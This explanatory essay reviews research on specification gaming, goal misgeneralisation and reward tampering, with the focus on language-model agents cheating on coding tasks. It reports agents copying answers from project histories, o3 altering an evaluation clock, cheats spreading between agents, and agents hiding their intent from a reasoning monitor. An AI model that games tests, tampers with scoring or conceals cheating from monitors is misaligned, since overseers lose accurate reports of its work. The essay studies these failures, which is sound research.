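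These results depend on assumptions, such as that the stored reward function has no other effect on the world, and Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy them. The designs also would not fix the boat's behavior, because the boat never altered its reward function. Later in 2020, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* tested agents that take one action but ask for feedback on a separately chosen one. An action that corrupts the feedback then has no special advantage, because the feedback isn't about that action.

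The closest idea to a remedy for false assumptions is in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds paper. An agent could treat its reward function as a clue to what the designer wants, and ask a person when the intention is unclear.

### Two objections on LessWrong

When the essay appeared on LessWrong, John Wentworth, who writes there about AI alignment, thought it would be excellent for students new to the problem but mostly obvious to regular readers. He also questioned the division into three challenges, asking why designers would need to worry about the other two if they could faithfully capture the human concept of a task.

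Krakovna replied that the essay was meant as an accessible introduction for machine learning researchers, not as a principled breakdown of the problem. But she defended the division, arguing that even a reward function that captured the task perfectly would have to be implemented under correct assumptions about the environment and protected from tampering. Feldt's aircraft brake example supports her argument, since an overflow in the simulator made a sensible measure fail.

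Koen Holtman, another safety researcher, tried reading the essay as a designer of learning algorithms would. In its diagram, an arrow leads from algorithm design to the words "specification gaming is valid", which seemed to him to tell such readers that they had nothing to contribute. He called this a "non-call-to-action". Krakovna agreed that the message should be clearer. In the long term, she answered, researchers who are in a position to deploy an advanced system should look for general solutions to specification problems instead of patching each one.

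Holtman's objection is about more than presentation. An agent that corrects false assumptions, or has no incentive to tamper, needs a different algorithm as well as a better reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some common algorithms may naturally protect their current reward function, while others may naturally ignore changes to it. The essay's sharp separation of algorithm from specification therefore hides how much algorithm designers can contribute.

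### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

Four of the essay's authors later helped to show that a correct reward function is not enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a bot that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it, although following earned no reward in itself. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still followed and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could see the rewards it was getting.

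This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simpler example, where an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learns to go to the end of the level instead, because the coin was usually there in training. That paper also treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, whereas the essay treats it as a specification problem.

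Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one the designers intend, the one they build into the system, and the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the first two, and goal misgeneralisation from a gap between the last two.

The essay could be defended on the grounds that its definition of task specification includes the training environment, and that training with only reliable guides was a poor choice of environment. The definition would then cover the sphere agent, but the essay's advice on rewards still wouldn't help, since the reward was already right. More varied training can help. In another test by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present, kept collecting too many shields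 after the monsters were gone, but agents trained in 100-step games did not. However, it is hard to know in advance which kinds of variety a system will need.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples reveal little about how common it is. The failure can also be hard to distinguish from specification gaming. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to give informative answers to everything. But OpenAI had told the people judging its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. If so, the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the judges had disagreed, and Shah and colleagues did not settle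 which explanation was correct.

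## Have the essay's warning and remedies held up since 2020?

Krakovna and colleagues wrote at the end of their essay that specification problems "are likely to become more challenging in the future" as AI systems get better at satisfying a specification at the expense of the intended outcome. Their evidence came mostly from games and simulated bodies. Since 2024, most new evidence has come from language models working as agents, which read files, run commands and write code to complete tasks. Companies release new models every few months, so researchers can give several generations the same tasks and check whether gaming increases.

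In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to beat a chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they act, often hacked the test instead of trying to outplay the engine. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

This fits the forecast, but the two groups of models differ in more than ability. Reasoning models also go through more reinforcement learning, which gives them more practice at maximizing a score. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found signs that this training matters. On tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, exploit rates across 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives a rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero without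 its extra reinforcement learning. That comparison covers only one pair of models. Still, Sonnet 4.5 was a strong model when Thaman tested it, so ability alone doesn't seem to produce gaming.

### Cheating rates across generations

Gaming is hard to count, because somebody has to decide whether each success was honest. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by altering the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written description, for example by requiring 3 where the description implies 2. They told the agents to follow the description, so any solution that passed the tests had cheated.

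When each task had one altered test, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of short programming problems. More capable models generally cheated more on the software projects, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks that do have honest solutions. Language models judged 3,810 successful attempts and recorded a violation only when they found evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited a weakness that mattered for its grade. Many violations came from SWEBench Pro, a set of tasks in which agents fix real software. A project's stored history sometimes still contained the developers' later fix, and agents looked it up.

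On 49 tasks that both models passed, Claude Opus 4.7 committed violations on 24% and its successor, Fable 5, on 73%. Fable 5 alone committed violations on 25 of these tasks, and Opus 4.7 alone on one. Among OpenAI's models, the violation rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence for the essay's claim that better systems find loopholes that worse ones miss.

Then the rates fell, to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the drop comes from how the rate is calculated, since it counts only passed tasks and a model that stops copying an answer may fail the task. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rate fell from 67% to 11%. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment. They had not given every model the same access to the internet and to project histories, and a change in access may have contributed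 to the drop.

In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) removed that access. Nine models attempted 20 hard tasks three times each, with no internet connection and no later history to find. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some extended the search to the rest of the computer, though Gui's most serious category includes listing installed software, which an engineer might do for innocent reasons. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were not among the nine, so the experiment can't explain why their rates fell.

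Gui argues that the behaviour is a shortcut models learned in training environments that leaked the answer, not a sign of intelligence. This is an inference, because the recorded attempts don't show how the models came to behave this way. If Gui is right, developers could reduce gaming by cleaning up their training environments, even as models improve. Capability would still matter, because a model has to be able to find a leak before training can reward it for finding one.

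Other measurements show no steady rise in cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% for three successive OpenAI models. The last of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a violation on 68% of Luo and colleagues' matched tasks. The two studies count different things, but a gap that large suggests that cheating rates depend on the tasks as much as on the model.

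The forecast has therefore held up on whether capable systems can find ways to game a task, but less well on how often they will do so, because the rate also depends on training, access and instructions.

### How one cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much an agent's surroundings affect its behavior. Its 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, used *ImpossibleBench* problems in which one visible test was wrong. Agents were told not to tailor their code to particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task as specified.

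When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of every member's submissions, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Lone agents also cheated far more often when Vaid added one sentence telling them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the 68 agents told this, 30 cheated without having seen another agent do it, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told and had an empty team record. The agents were no longer in training, but the result supports the essay's broad definition of a task specification, because a remark about how the checker works changed what they treated as their task.

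Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat and its label cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents permission and shows them a method that works, and that after a rejection they lose the permission but can still see the method. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before any cheat was accepted. In teams where one member had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

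Four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted. Cheating also varied by problem. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

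### When the model knows what the user wanted

One of Krakovna's readers objected that "gaming" suggests a deliberate violation. The word is a poor fit for a simulated creature falling over, but a better one for some language models. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models impossible coding tasks and then asked for a final report. In all 55 cases of cheating, the model explained in its report that it had written code to fit the faulty test. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had not mentioned this during the task in any of their 52 cases. Rogero notes that agents sometimes break an instruction even while citing it in their reasoning.

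*Principled interpretability of reward hacking* found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated less at chess and tic-tac-toe when they had a workable honest alternative, so whether a model cheats also seems to depend on how cheating compares with its other options.

However, a model may know a rule without recognizing that it is breaking it. When AISI asked models about their attempted cheating, the models did not always acknowledge it, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. Vaid's agents, too, often justified a cheat by pointing out that the system had accepted one before. An explanation given afterwards can't establish what led a model to cheat.

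The objection to "gaming" is weaker for these cases, but "specification" now fits less well. Vaid's written instructions forbade the cheat, so an agent that cheated passed the automated test without satisfying the literal statement of its task. This counts as specification gaming if the test is the specification. If the instructions are the specification, the behaviour looks more like goal misgeneralisation, in which a model rewarded in training for passing tests keeps trying to pass them when the user wants something else.

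The Lego agent flipped its brick because its reward didn't distinguish flipping the brick from lifting it. A coding agent that has read the rule has already been told what its developers want, so they also have to train it to give the rule more weight than passing the test.

### Has an agent gained control of its reward?

Krakovna knew of no real agent that had taken control of its reward channel. Some cases now come much closer to this than the Qbert bug did. According to Zhong and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 had altered the clock function that an evaluation used to time its program, which changed the measurement but not the program's real speed.

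Claude Mythos Preview, in an example from *Reward Hacking*, a web page about the model's behaviour, moved a program's main computation outside the timed section. The clock still worked correctly, but it no longer timed the main computation. By Krakovna's definitions that is gaming, while o3's change to the clock is tampering.

METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's attempts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 0.7% of its attempts on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. Luo and colleagues cite a possible reason for the difference, which is that agents could see the scoring function on RE-Bench. That fits the essay's argument that an agent may interfere with an objective it can access.

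Krakovna's remark is therefore out of date if "reward channel" includes the code that calculates a score. But o3 changed a score in an evaluation, not the signal used to train it. Hijacking the whole computer, as in the essay's extreme example, would require much wider control.

### Reward models and automatic tests

Reward models learned from human feedback still make mistakes that an agent could exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open-source reward models on pairs of answers, one genuine and one designed to score well without being good. The models scored the genuine answer higher between 67.5% and 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On one kind of attack, "hedge stripping", one model scored the genuine answer higher only 21% of the time. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack.

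*HARVE* measures a reward model's errors on fixed pairs of answers, not the effect of training an agent against that model for a long time. Such training, called over-optimisation, makes the errors worse because it pushes the agent towards answers that the model scores too highly. The true reward often rises at first and then collapses, as in the Atari experiment with a frozen reward model.

For coding, many developers now avoid reward models by rewarding agents when their code passes tests. This removes errors of human judgment, but the tests can be wrong or incomplete. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained small language models on rewards of this kind. Cheating began as the true reward levelled off in two of the models, and as it fell in others. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a reward model.

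### How complete can a specification be?

The essay also recommended fuller specifications. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a simplified reward function can safely stand in for the true one. They compare policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the first reward function, and J₂(π) the total under the second. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

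J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An agent that switches from π to π′ then scores higher on the first reward function and lower on the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it will choose cleaning the attic over cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the kitchen may stay dirty, but no choice that improves the robot's score makes the owner worse off.

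That safety disappears if the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose one policy cleans the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten, which earns 0.9 under the robot's reward and is worth 1.9 to the owner. A second policy always cleans the attic and never the kitchen, which earns 1 and is worth 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the robot's reward by 0.1 but costs the owner nearly half the value.

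Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. The value of a policy is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F is how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. Each policy is thus a point whose coordinates are the values of F, and a reward function ranks these points by how far they lie in some direction. The policies that can act at random fill a solid region. If two reward functions point in different directions, there is always a small step inside the region that is an improvement by one and a loss by the other.

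Two reward functions are therefore unhackable over all such policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The same is true for only the policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are almost free of randomness, because both groups still contain a solid region.

With a finite set of policies there are gaps between the points, so a reward function can change direction slightly without reversing the ranking of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two of the policies differ in how often they take some action, every true reward can be paired with another reward function that is unhackable and neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Without randomness, the cleaning robot has only eight policies, which is why leaving out the kitchen was safe. Someone choosing between five finished agents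 could likewise use a simpler test than the true objective. But the proof starts from the true reward, so it is little help to a designer who can't write that reward down.

The theorem means that almost no incomplete specification can be guaranteed safe from gaming, but it does not imply that agents will game one. A reward counts as hackable if any reversal is possible, however small or unlikely. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because the robot could in theory solve climate change instead of washing dishes, which would earn it a low reward. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. They recommend checking an agent's behaviour before deployment instead of relying on its reward.

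Better instructions can greatly reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on short programming problems with contradictory tests. The strictest, which told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The loosest asked models to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so the contradictory request might partly explain the cheating. But a version that did not ask them to pass the tests also produced rates above 85%. Stricter wording helped less on the larger software projects, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%.

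### False assumptions and second loopholes

The essay left open how to build agents that correct mistaken assumptions. Zhong and colleagues found that it helps to let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, which resembles the earlier suggestion that an agent could ask a person when the intention is unclear. With this option, GPT-5's cheating on the software projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The later Opus 5.5 reported every faulty test in Vaid's experiment, although it still cheated on 2.8% of Ghosh's impossible tasks.

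The essay used an imaginary traffic system to illustrate a false assumption, and coding benchmarks provide a real example. Their builders assumed that an agent would have to work out the fix, but the answer was sometimes stored in the project history. Luo and colleagues also show why such a loophole can be hard to close. In one task, a repair blocked access to the answer through the project history, and the original exploit no longer worked. But another readable copy remained elsewhere, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts.

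That case is stronger evidence for Krakovna's doubts about patching than a long list of unrelated loopholes. The team then removed the extra copy, and new attempts did not reach the answer. In another task, three models had copied a published description of a robot, each from a different place. Blocking individual addresses would have left others open, so the researchers cut off internet access. Fable 5 then solved the task honestly in one of three attempts, and the other two models failed all of theirs. No attempt reached the protected information after the final repairs in Luo and colleagues' three case studies, but three cases are too few to show how often patching succeeds.

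### Tampering and incentives

Developers have mostly tried to keep agents from reaching answers and scoring systems by restricting their access. Luo and colleagues report that DeepSeek limited file and network access after agents in training looked for answers by unintended routes. The team behind another model, MiMo-V2.6, uses a separate agent to search training environments for leaks. These measures remove the opportunity to cheat but not the incentive. Everitt and colleagues had wanted to design agents that have no incentive to tamper.

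Skalse and colleagues question whether tampering needs a separate theory. They treat it as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the description of the environment included tampering's effects. This assumes that the designer can observe those effects, but an agent that controls the sensors may be able to hide them.

Uesato, Mikulik and Leike, who helped write the essay, later studied a further danger with Monte MacDiarmid and others. Their 2025 experiments suggest that a model that learns to game its coding tasks in training can also begin to misbehave in other ways. The model did worse on every misalignment test they used as it learned to game the tasks, but not in a comparison run that penalised gaming.

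Penalising agents for cheating can teach them to hide it. Vaid cites 2025 experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read an agent's reasoning and the training reward included the monitor's verdict. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning.
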